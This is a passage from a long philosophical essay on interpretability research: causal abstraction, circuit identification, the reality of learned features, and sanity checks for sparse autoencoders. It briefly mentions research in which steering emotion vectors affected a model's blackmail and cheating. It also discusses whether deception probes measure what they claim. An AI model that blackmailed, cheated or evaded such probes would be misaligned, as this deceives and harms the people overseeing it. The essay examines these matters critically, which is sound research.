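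The third premise of the manipulation argument therefore assumes too much, because it doesn't separate whether the item exists from what it represents. The results for "desperate" would be a remarkable coincidence if the direction had nothing to do with desperation, but not if it stood for urgency or for having run out of acceptable options.

The vectors depend partly on the investigators. Sofroniew and colleagues chose the 171 emotion words, and a different list would have given different vectors. They also found that the vectors differ mainly in how pleasant and how intense the emotions are, as in studies of human emotion, but they say a simple text-embedding model would probably show the same pattern. The pattern is therefore weak evidence about Claude. The vectors' effects on blackmail and cheating are much stronger evidence, because those effects depend on how the rest of the model uses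 the vectors.

### The same dispute about brains

Neuroscientists say that some cells in a rat's brain represent places and that a region of the human brain represents faces. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether to take these claims literally. Bence Nanay defends entity realism about mental representations. Eric Thomson and Gualtiero Piccinini think the debate should be over, because experimenters have observed and manipulated neural representations.

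Richmond replies that manipulating something shows that it exists, not that it is a representation. Someone who stubs their toe on a tree has excellent evidence that the tree exists, but biologists still have no definition of a tree, and ecologists don't need one. Frances Egan and other deflationists hold the related view that talk of representation is a helpful gloss on a theory that one could state without it.

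Richmond is still a realist about such explanations, as with the computer on the beach, and thinks that evidence can decide between them. For instance, the activity of place cells is correlated with both where a mouse is and where it intends to turn. Richmond prefers the first description, because the second correlation arises only from mice drifting to one side of the path as they prepare to turn. Researchers could work this out without defining representation. They could choose between the labels "desperate" and "urgent" in the same way, by finding situations that are urgent but not desperate and seeing which label predicts what the model does.

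## Circuits: what it takes for a network to run an algorithm

A correct label for a direction describes only one stage of a computation. Anyone who proposes a circuit claims that the network follows certain steps from input to output, and so runs a particular algorithm. Philosophers found it hard to explain what such claims mean long before anyone made them about neural networks.

### Rocks and word processors

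On one natural account, a physical system runs a program if we can pair its physical states with the program's states so that the two change in step. Hilary Putnam argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that, on this account, every ordinary object runs every finite automaton without inputs, which is a simple kind of program. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) explains Putnam's construction.

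A rock can be described as running a program that alternates between two states, A and B. Radiation from its surroundings keeps changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. Over a period of seven minutes, let s1 be the set of states the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the set for the second, and so on up to s7. If we define state a as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and state b as "s2 or s4 or s6", the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, just as the program goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. The same method works for any other program of this kind. The philosopher Shagrir describes a similar claim by John Searle, who said in 1992 that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

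The argument runs:

1. A system runs a program if some pairing of its states with the program's states makes the two change in step.
2. For almost any system and any program, there is such a pairing.
3. So almost every system runs every program.
4. So the claim that a system runs a particular program gives us no information about the system.

Chalmers rejects the first premise, because a real implementation must also behave correctly in situations that did not arise. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that was neither a nor b. Most programs also have states that a given run never reaches, and Putnam's pairing leaves these out.

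However, Chalmers shows that a small change to the construction meets both objections. Suppose the rock contains a clock, meaning any part that reliably passes through a fixed sequence of states, and a dial, meaning any part that stays where someone sets it. The first dial setting can stand for the program's actual run, the second for a run that starts from a state the first run never reached, and so on. Every transition in the program then has a physical counterpart that would occur if someone set the dial to the right position. Chalmers therefore also requires the system's parts to match the program's. If a program stores ten numbers, the system needs ten corresponding parts, and changing one must affect the others as the program specifies.

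### Matching under intervention

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, turn this idea into something researchers can test on neural networks. They treat both the network L and the algorithm H as causal models, which are sets of variables with rules for calculating some of them from others. To align the two, a researcher assigns each variable of the algorithm its own group of values in the network, without overlaps, and a rule for reading the variable off the group. Some of the network's values may belong to no group. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

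τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every edit i that the alignment covers. Here Run(L_i) stands for all the values in the network after the edit, τ translates these into the algorithm's variables, and ω(i) is the corresponding edit to the algorithm. So if we edit the network, run it and translate the result, we must get the same answer as if we had edited and run the algorithm.

The usual edit is an interchange intervention, a form of patching. The researcher runs the network on one input (the source) and copies the values that supposedly carry some variable into a run on another input (the base). Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

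Trained networks seldom keep each variable in its own neurons. In one test, a network saw two pairs of objects and had to judge whether the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) recount in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that researchers could not find this algorithm in any grouping of the network's neurons, but found it after rotating the activation space. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore define implementation in two steps. A researcher first redescribes the system in new variables, using some permitted class of mappings, and then looks for groups of these variables that match the algorithm's variables.

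### Two ways to compute XOR

XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is true. One algorithm for it computes *either* (A or B) and *both* (A and B), then returns "either and not both". Another computes *only A* (A and not B) and *only B* (B and not A), then returns "only A or only B".

| Inputs A, B | Either | Both | Only A | Only B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
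| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two algorithms produce the same outputs, but an interchange intervention can distinguish them. Let the base input be (1, 0) and the source input be (0, 1). In the second algorithm, copying *only A* from the source changes it from 1 to 0. *Only B* is still 0, so the output also changes from 1 to 0. In the first algorithm, *either* and *both* have the same values on these two inputs, so swapping them changes nothing. If swapping a neuron's value changes a network's output here, the first algorithm cannot be the full account of how the network works.

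A network can nevertheless pass the tests for both algorithms. Suppose its first layer has neurons for *either* and *both*, and a third that copies A. Its second layer has two neurons:

- *only A* is on if *either* is on, *both* is off and the copy of A is on.
- *only B* is on if *either* is on, *both* is off and the copy of A is off.

The output is on if at least one of these two is on.

We test the first algorithm by replacing the values of *either* and *both* in the first layer. Whatever values we insert, one of the second-layer neurons turns on if *either* is 1 and *both* is 0, and none does otherwise, so the output is what the first algorithm predicts. We test the second by replacing the values of the neurons in the second layer. The output depends only on whether at least one of them is on, as the second algorithm predicts, so both algorithms score 100%.

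The two explanations of this network are compatible, since each describes one layer of a longer computation and leaves out the other. In some other arrangements, they could not both pass the tests. Suppose all four neurons were in one layer and the output depended on nothing else. If we start from (1, 0) and copy the value of *either* from (0, 0), *only A* is on and the other three neurons are off, and the first algorithm predicts an output of 0. We get the same four values if we start from (0, 0) and copy the value of *only A* from (1, 0), but the second algorithm predicts an output of 1. The network cannot give both outputs, so it must fail at least one of the tests.

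### Forty-five thousand explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for both algorithms in a network that had learned XOR. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough that they could try every possible circuit.

They searched in two ways. First they started from the two algorithms and tried assigning the variables to every possible group of neurons. They found 159 assignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. Then they started from the network and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly when they removed everything else. On average, they could label a circuit's neurons as logic gates in 535.8 ways that fitted the activations, or about 45,500 ways across all 85.

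One neuron can have several labels because someone has to choose which of its values count as 1. Suppose a neuron's value is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are on. It is an *either* neuron if values above 0.5 count as 1, and a *both* neuron if only values above 1.5 do.

The figure of 45,500 is less alarming than it looks because the second search involved no swaps and counted two circuits as different even if they differed by a single connection. The 159 assignments are harder to dismiss because they passed the field's standard causal test. Some of these assignments may be compatible, like the two descriptions of the five-neuron network, but Méloux and colleagues count explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, since each then implies a different causal path from input to output.

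The problem got worse in larger networks. As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms, and from 38 to 910,000 in the one that started from circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment. But networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. XOR has only four possible inputs (apart from the small amounts of noise the researchers added), so an explanation has few chances to fail. A language model has far more inputs but also far more parts, and these experiments do not show which difference has the larger effect on the number of explanations.

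Méloux and colleagues ask whether having many explanations is a problem. They compare it with classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different basic quantities but predict the same motions. People who only want to predict or control a network can use whichever explanation is most convenient, but realists want the true algorithm, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that recovering it requires evidence that singles it out. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring researchers to justify leaving parts of a network out of an explanation. This would help with the five-neuron network, where each algorithm ignores the layer the other uses and neither omission could be justified. They doubt that a preference for simplicity would be enough, since a completely different explanation might need only one more neuron.

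### Any network, any algorithm

Rotating the activation space helped researchers find the algorithm for comparing pairs, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require the mapping to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction any network implements any algorithm for its task, provided that:

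- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, there are activations that would produce each possible output.
- The network is big enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third conditions suggest why this is possible. If every input leaves a unique trace in the activations, a complicated enough mapping can identify the input, compute the algorithm's variables itself, and select new activations that produce whatever output the algorithm requires. The mapping then does the computation, much as the decoder did when it found the primes in a row of zeros.

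The proof shows only that a suitable mapping exists, and it might still be impossible to find in practice. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained mappings on language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". Their algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned. If we copy the variable's value from "Mark and Ann found a coin. Mark gave it to" into the sentence about the mango, the algorithm should output "Kristi".

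With a flexible non-linear mapping, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on models with random weights, which could not do the task. The theorem does not strictly cover these models because it assumes that the network solves the task, so the experiment suggests that the problem is wider than the proof implies. The researchers could also align the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which had failed to learn the task, though less accurately than with the random ones. For the largest model, an eight-layer mapping was almost perfect at every stage of training. Linear mappings came close to that only at the end, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

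However, when Sutter and colleagues tested a non-linear mapping on sentences whose names had not appeared in its training data, accuracy was low. The mapping had apparently learned how to handle particular names rather than how the model keeps track of who gives something to whom. In a separate experiment on a small network that compared pairs, an algorithm that began by copying the first object scored only about 50%, even with a non-linear mapping. Sutter and colleagues think their mapping was too weak in that case, since the necessary information seemed to be present.

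Researchers who allow only linear mappings may miss algorithms that a network runs in some other way, but if they allow any mapping, they can find whatever algorithm they look for.

### Which mappings should count

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but don't think the definition of implementation needs to change. In their view, we can use a causal explanation to work out how to control a system and what would happen if we changed it. We can use even a very contrived mapping this way for the inputs it covers. They therefore accept that every network implements every algorithm for its task in a minimal sense, but they don't think every such claim explains something interesting.

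One of their examples is a system that compares two shapes and two faces. It works out whether the shapes match and separately calculates the final answer in one step, without working out whether the faces match. We can still define a variable for whether the faces match, because the faces match exactly when the system's other two values agree. With this variable, the system counts as running the three-step algorithm that checks each pair and then compares the results. But to change the supposed "shapes match" variable on its own, we would have to rewire how the system calculates its final answer. Most people would deny that the system really runs the algorithm.

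Geiger, Harding and Icard think this intuition is about good explanation. When we explain a system's observed behaviour, we usually also want to know how it will handle new inputs or how further training will change it. Suppose a child correctly compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If the child does this by checking each pair and comparing the results, we would expect the same method to work with arrows pointing up or down. But the child must be able to fit arrows into the same procedure, and a mapping that depends on quirks of the original shapes and faces gives us no reason to expect that they can.

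They cite an encouraging result from Huang and colleagues, who located causal variables in language models using only linear mappings. Finding them helped predict how well the models would do on altered versions of a task. For example, a model that judges whether a price lies between two numbers might be given prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. Such successful predictions provide independent evidence, as the sighting of Neptune did.

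This is a principled reason to prefer some mappings to others, but it does not justify a general rule that mappings must be linear. For now, linearity is a reasonable stipulation. Later parts of a network can easily read linearly stored information, and Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no large pretrained language model in which anyone has found a causal variable with a non-linear representation. Sutter and colleagues also lean towards linear mappings in their language-model experiment, because these tracked the model's performance, but they admit that they cannot turn that intuition into a formal argument. However, small recurrent networks do store sequences non-linearly, and a general rule would wrongly exclude those variables.

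Generalisation is a better criterion because a mapping of any form can fail it. The failure on new names counts against the non-linear mappings without any assumption about how networks store information. Someone still has to decide which new inputs make a fair test. If a network runs a simple algorithm on English names but does something else with Japanese ones, it would be wrong to conclude that it never runs the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this dependence on our interests, and expect the right restrictions to differ between kinds of system and task. A realist can accept it too, as long as the claim specifies the inputs, because whether the mapping's predictions about them are right is then an objective question.

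### Testing published circuits

Researchers who study language models often look for the parts that do a job before they try to describe the algorithm. According to the circuit hypothesis, models carry out their abilities mainly through small subnetworks. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned this into three strict statistical tests:

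- **Equivalence:** on a random example, the circuit should be about as likely to do better than the full model as to do worse.
- **Independence:** if one removes the circuit, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's performance.
- **Minimality:** no connection in the circuit should be unnecessary. The researchers added random paths to the circuit and checked whether each original connection mattered more than the connections in these paths.

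To run a circuit without the rest of the model, they usually replaced the missing inputs with values from a similar prompt that lacked the crucial information. In one task, the model had to complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The replacement values came from the same sentence with 1901 as the starting year, so almost any ending would be valid.

They tested six circuits. Two came from small transformers whose weights other researchers had compiled from a program, so the correct circuit was known. The other four came from earlier studies of trained models.

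| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (naming the next variable in a description of code) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object (who received the gift) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (giving a later year) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

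The two circuits that failed every test, greater-than and indirect-object, were the only ones from GPT-2 small, an older but real language model. The induction and docstring circuits came from toy transformers. Shi and colleagues removed about half of the greater-than circuit's connections and about 20% of the indirect-object circuit's, and each still reproduced the model's behaviour equally well.

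But the four circuits do contain parts that matter for the task, although either their boundaries are wrong or the model has no sharp boundaries to find. The circuits from GPT-2 reproduced its behaviour better than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. Removing any of the four also did significantly more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model.

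A failed independence test is especially hard to interpret. Suppose a model has two pathways that can each identify the recipient of a gift. A researcher who found one would have found a real mechanism, but the circuit would fail the test because removing it would leave the other pathway in place. Passing the equivalence and independence tests is also limited evidence, because it means only that the data did not reveal a discrepancy, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often the tests would miss one. In the removal experiments, strangely, replacing the values in the entire model did less damage on both GPT-2 tasks than replacing only those in the circuit. This happened when the replacements came from similar prompts but not when they were zeros, so the damage from removing a circuit depends partly on what replaces it.

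None of the three tests checks which algorithm a circuit runs. A circuit could pass all three and still allow several descriptions of its steps, as the XOR circuits did.

### Circuits in a replacement model

The nodes of these circuits are whole attention heads and MLP layers, which may each do several jobs. In March 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, whose nodes are learned features. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts the outputs of the model's MLP layers from a small number of active features, rather than reconstructing the activation it receives. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLP layers with these features gives a replacement model, whose output matched the original's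 in about half of cases.

A model that disagrees with the original half the time cannot explain it very well, so the researchers build a corrected version for each prompt. They copy the attention patterns from the original model's run on that prompt, and add an error term at each MLP step:

original MLP output = total contribution of the features + error

The graph then shows how strongly each token, feature and error term contributes to later features and to the output. The researchers remove the weaker contributions to make the graph readable.

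The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on its prompt, but this is not evidence for the features, because the error terms guarantee it. If the true output at some step is 10 and the features contribute 7, the error term is 3. If they contribute only 1, the error term is 9, and the total is still 10. A better measure is how much of the graph's influence on the output passes through features instead of error terms. Even if little passes through error terms, the features may not interact as the original model's parts do. A feature that contributes to many layers could replace a chain of steps in the original with a single step. The graph might then describe the replacement model accurately but show the wrong algorithm for the original.

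A circuit in the replacement model is therefore a hypothesis about the original, which researchers can test by intervening on the original. In their best-known example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the activity of the Texas features in the original model with that of California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is effectively an interchange intervention, and because simply damaging the model would be very unlikely to produce that specific answer, it is strong evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step. But it doesn't confirm the rest of the graph, much of which nobody has tested separately.

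Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Readers who saw only the published examples would expect a much higher rate. An explanation can satisfy a researcher and still be wrong, so a quarter is not the share of prompts explained correctly. The model may also use an algorithm on the other prompts that the graphs failed to reveal. Because the graphs copy the model's attention patterns, they cannot explain why the model moved information from one word to another, which may be the most important step on some prompts.

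## What a prediction must show before it supports belief

When researchers replaced Texas features with California ones and the model answered "Sacramento", they had good evidence for the step through the state, because nobody had used that answer to draw the graph. Most evidence for features is weaker than this. Suppose someone reads the 20 passages that activate an SAE direction most strongly and labels it "French". The label could then succeed in four ways:

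1. It fits the 20 passages.
2. It predicts which new passages from the same collection will activate the direction.
3. It predicts the effect of an intervention, for example that boosting the direction will make the model answer in French.
4. It predicts something of a new kind, for example that a second model will lack the direction if its developers remove all the French from its training text.

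Fitting a label to the 20 passages is easy, because a patient reader can find some description that fits almost any 20. If the label also fits new passages, it wasn't just tailored to the old ones, but the new passages share any quirks of the collection. One image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow, and testing it on more photographs from the same source would not have exposed the mistake. A successful intervention shows more than correlation, although a large edit can put the network in states it never normally enters. A wrong label is least likely to succeed at a prediction of a new kind, because rival labels seldom imply the same result.

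### Old evidence and new evidence

Philosophers disagree about whether it matters that a theorist had the evidence before proposing the theory. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell argued that a theory could not predict a surprising result by chance, and John Stuart Mill replied that such predictions impress only "the ignorant vulgar" (*Prediction versus Accommodation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018). Many later defenders of Whewell's view count evidence as novel if the theorist did not use it to build the theory, even if it was already known. By this standard, Mercury's orbit was a novel success for Einstein, just as the sighting of Neptune was for Le Verrier.

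Patrick Maher's thought experiment from 1988 makes the best case for novelty. One person watches 99 coin tosses, reports the results and predicts that toss 100 will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results before the first toss, also predicting heads for toss 100, and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust only the second person about toss 100. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so even someone who initially put the odds at a trillion to one against anyone being able to predict coin tosses should conclude that the second person has a method.

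In Marc Lange's version of the example, the 99 tosses alternate between tails and heads, and we would trust both people about equally. Lange thinks what matters is whether the parts of a hypothesis are connected, so that success with some is a reason to expect success with the rest. The label "French" meets this condition, but someone who writes labels after reading the passages can easily produce one that doesn't, such as "French, or coffins, or the word 'whereas'."

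John Maynard Keynes thought the special value of prediction was imaginary. He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and that this reason provides the extra support. Others object that a theory's standing shouldn't depend on what its inventor happened to know. Colin Howson gave a simple case where evidence known before the hypothesis is good evidence for it. If someone draws 1,000 tickets from an urn, replacing each one, and 300 are black, they can reasonably conclude that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black, even though they based this hypothesis on the same draws. According to *State of the field*, a 2013 survey of the debate, predictivists now largely agree that such evidence gives some support, and claim only that predictions give more.

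Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test explains both the urn and the coins. A hypothesis passes a severe test if it would probably have failed the test if it were false. If only 10% of the tickets were black, a draw of 1,000 would almost never contain 300 black ones, so the estimate of 30% has passed a severe test. A language model that writes labels for SAE directions will produce a label whether or not the direction means anything, so the label's fit with the passages the model has read is not a severe test.

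John Worrall's account applies to SAEs. Physicists can calculate the wavelength of sodium light from the stripes it makes after passing through two slits. The stripes support that wavelength only if light is a wave, which other evidence has to show. Similarly, training an SAE uses activations to find the best directions, assuming that activations are sums of a few directions. A good fit is weak evidence for that assumption, because training can adjust millions of numbers to achieve it.

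### A variable that passes and one that does not

Freeborn's test for learned variables is whether a relationship survives every change that is irrelevant according to theory. The test is part of a fuller account of when physicists should believe in such variables, in which Freeborn distinguishes three achievements. *Prediction* is accuracy on cases not used for fitting. *Discovery* is finding a quantity of the right form for a large-scale theory, such as one number that summarises many particles. *Certification* is having good reason to think that the quantity belongs to that theory.

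Let T be all the changes one might make to a system, and T_irr the irrelevant ones. A quantity that passes the test is an "effective variable", and one that fails under even one irrelevant change is a "proxy". Experimenters only ever test some of the changes, T_obs, so

T_obs ⊆ T_irr ⊆ T

and more data of the same kind won't bridge the gap between the first two. To certify the quantity, scientists must fix T_irr in advance and have good reason to expect the relationship to survive all of it. A quantity can be an effective variable before anyone is in a position to certify it.

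Freeborn's successful case is the Ising model, which represents a magnet as a grid of spins that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. Above a critical temperature T_c, the overall alignment disappears. Near T_c, the distance ξ over which spins are correlated grows as

ξ ∼ |T − T_c|^(−ν)

where T is now the temperature. In two dimensions ν is exactly 1, so halving the gap to the critical temperature doubles the distance.

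In 2018 Maciej Koch-Janusz and Zohar Ringel trained a neural network to compress a small block of spins into a single variable while keeping as much information as possible about distant spins. They left a buffer between the block and the distant spins so that the network could not succeed by recording short-range detail. The network learned the majority rule, in which the new variable takes the value of most spins in the block. By applying this rule repeatedly, they estimated the exponent ν at 1.0 ± 0.15, although they had never given the network the energy formula, the rule or the exponent.

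This is only one number from one model, and the margin of error is wide. Freeborn's case for certification also relies on two other things:

- **A range fixed in advance.** Physicists already have a theory of which changes matter near the critical temperature. The shape of the grid and weak extra forces between spins do not, but the number of dimensions, the symmetry between up and down and sufficiently long-range forces do.
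- **A reason to trust the method.** Gordon and colleagues showed in 2021 that, under certain assumptions, this kind of compression keeps the quantities whose correlations fade most slowly with distance. These are the ones that govern large-scale behaviour.

The same strategy worked on a model of tiles covering a grid, where the correct large-scale variable is much less obvious. It gave 1.00037 for a quantity whose theoretical value is 1. Freeborn argues that the Ising variable would deserve certification even if nobody had recognised it as the majority rule.

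"Softness" does not yet pass. When a liquid cools into a glass, most of its particles barely move, while small groups suddenly rearrange. Researchers described each particle's surroundings by a list of numbers F and trained a classifier to separate particles about to rearrange from stable ones. Softness is the classifier's output,

S = w·F − b

where w is a list of learned weights and b a threshold. In simulations, about 90% of particles on the verge of rearranging had positive softness. (This is not the chance that a particle with positive softness will rearrange, which could be far lower.) Softness also fits a plausible formula for how often particles rearrange at different temperatures, as if it controlled the height of an energy barrier.

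But nobody knows what physical property the weighted sum measures, and there is no agreed theory of glasses that specifies which changes in material, density or preparation should leave the formula intact. In 2024, Swain, Ridout and Nemenman tested the procedure on an artificial system whose true barrier they knew. With a realistic amount of data, the procedure still predicted well and the formula still seemed to hold, but the estimated barrier was systematically too low.

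Freeborn concludes that scientists should suspend judgement about softness. It has not been certified, but calling it a proxy would require evidence that its relationship to rearrangement fails under a change that shouldn't matter. Physicists could certify it if a theory made enough varied predictions in advance and they came true. One such prediction might be that raising the density changes how many particles are soft but not how softness relates to rearrangement. Even then, an empiricist could expect the relationship to hold across the whole range without believing that softness is real.

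### What should stay the same in a language model

Freeborn does not apply this account to language models, but it transfers quite easily. Softness has the same formula as a linear probe, a weighted sum of measurements minus a threshold. Much as with softness, anyone can calculate the reading of a deception probe exactly, and the probe may predict well, but what it measures is an open question.

The harder part is to find something to play the role of T_irr. There are several candidates, which would certify different claims.

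An exact theory covers changes of description, such as rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights to match. A feature that survives these changes isn't an artefact of the coordinates, but this is a modest result. Changes of instrument include changes to the SAE's random seed, size and training texts. The atomic theory predicts which features should survive these changes, and several of its predictions have come true, but it doesn't predict what any of the features mean.

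A claim about meaning is tested mainly by changing the input. Suppose a direction labelled "deception" is active on lies in business emails, in both English and Turkish, but not on bluffs in poker. One researcher might conclude that the label is wrong, and another that a bluff within the rules isn't deception. No current theory of language models can settle this, so a defender of the label can always redefine "deception" after a prediction fails.

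A researcher can at least state where a claim applies before running the experiment, so that the results can refute it. For example, they might claim that the direction is active whenever a speaker asserts something they believe to be false, in any of 12 named languages and on any topic, except in games and fiction. This is still weaker than the Ising case, because physicists have a theory that explains why untested magnets should behave like tested ones, while the researcher has only a list of conditions. Most features in language models, like softness, have therefore been neither confirmed nor refuted.

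### The dead salmon and the untrained network

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotional situations. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 1,000 tests will produce about 50 false alarms.

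*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with BERT, an early language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers, so the network could not have learned anything about films. When the researchers ran 300 film reviews through it, some components of its activations still correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe could predict which reviews were positive better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations.

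Larger experiments showed why a correction is not always enough. The researchers trained probes on each layer of the real BERT and of 100 randomised copies, using 1,000 reviews. Probes on every layer of the real model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than those on the random copies. This is probably because a random network still gives each word its own vector, so the average of the vectors in a review preserves a rough record of its words. The probe can then learn that "dreadful" indicates a negative review.

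For parts of speech, only the middle layers of BERT beat the random copies. In a test on place names, the word vectors of Pythia-160M already accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Passing them through randomised layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The last few trained layers clearly did better than the randomised ones, so the model had learned something about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

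*The Dead Salmons* sorts the failures of interpretability methods into four types:

- **Estimation error:** the result depends on luck, such as the sample of inputs, the random seed or the number of things tested.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly, as when someone uses one straight direction to describe a circle.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
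- **Mismatch between measurement and claim:** the researcher measures what a probe can extract, for example, but reports it as what the network computes.

The demonstration with 300 reviews combined estimation error with a mismatch. Better statistics can address the estimation error, and comparison with random networks can address much of the mismatch. The paper treats non-identifiability as the deepest problem because more data of the same kind will not solve it.

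To state that problem exactly, the paper treats an explanation as a surrogate model, meaning a simpler model that answers questions about the network. A researcher has to choose which questions to ask and how much weight each one gets (μ), which explanations to allow (ℰ), and how to score a wrong answer (D). The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = the average, over questions q drawn from μ, of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

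and the best explanation in ℰ is the one with the smallest error. No choice of questions is right for every purpose, but once someone has made these three choices, which explanation is best is an objective matter. The task is identifiable if only one explanation is best. If several answer every question perfectly, adding new questions can eliminate some of them but never adds any.

A null model is a network that resembles the real one but lacks the mechanism in question. One can randomise all the weights, randomise a single block, or use a copy from early in training, and each comparison answers a different question. If a researcher tests B null models and k of them score at least as well as the real network, the p-value is

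p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 20 null models, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual 5% threshold. Running this test on a probe takes little compute. The paper rightly calls it a low bar, because beating a random network shows that training contributed something, but not that the proposed label or mechanism is correct.

### Sparse autoencoders against chance

SAEs can also find interpretable features in models that have not been trained. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They sampled 100 directions from each SAE. A language model wrote a description of each direction, then used the description to judge which highlighted words really activated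 that direction. This tests predictions about new cases of the same kind.

In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped at every layer tested. As a control, the researchers fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, and the scores fell to near chance. So the scoring method can detect a complete absence of structure, but it didn't distinguish trained from random networks at this size. The gap between trained and random scores was wider in the smallest models, which fits earlier work where such scores separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones.

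Heap and colleagues found that the features themselves differed when they measured how evenly a direction's activity was spread over different words. A typical direction in the random networks responded to one word or a few, while directions in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract features. They conclude that a high average score is not evidence that SAEs have learned something from trained models, though they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from them.

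Two papers suggest better tests. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high description scores for SAEs trained on a random GPT-2, but those features did not reappear with new seeds. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features directly in the raw coordinates of three models, using a score on which 0.5 is chance. The trained models scored between 0.76 and 0.84, and their untrained counterparts between 0.60 and 0.68. In two of the untrained models, none of 175 candidates reached the threshold of 0.75, and in the third 11 did. A method can therefore pass a comparison with untrained models, so failing one reflects a problem with the method.

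*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomises the SAE instead of the network. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while keeping part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. These handicapped SAEs did almost as well as normal ones on three standard tests: 0.87 against 0.90 for how well descriptions predicted activations, 0.69 against 0.72 for finding a single direction that tracks a known concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. (An edit might make the model place Paris in Japan while still having its people speak French.)

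These results are less damaging than they first appear, because the handicap varied a great deal. One version, called soft-frozen, let every direction move until its cosine similarity to its random starting point fell to 0.8. That is an angle of about 37 degrees, and it allows a direction of the form

0.8 · (random start) + 0.6 · (anything training chooses)

which leaves plenty of room to learn. The fully frozen versions did noticeably worse:

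| | Normal SAE | Directions nearly frozen | Directions frozen | Encoder frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Editing facts | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The encoder determines when each feature is active. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features had descriptions that scored above 0.7, while the average score for a normal SAE was 0.90. An SAE with frozen directions can still learn when to use them, so it is unsurprising that people can describe its features.

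The experiment still matters for interventions, because SAEs whose directions were fixed at random achieved most of the normal score on editing facts, which is a causal test. With more than 70,000 directions to choose from, some combination can produce nearly any edit. So successful editing is evidence for particular learned directions only to the extent that it exceeds what random ones achieve. Korznikov and colleagues describe their result as a criticism of current evaluations, not a verdict against SAEs.

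### When separate models agree

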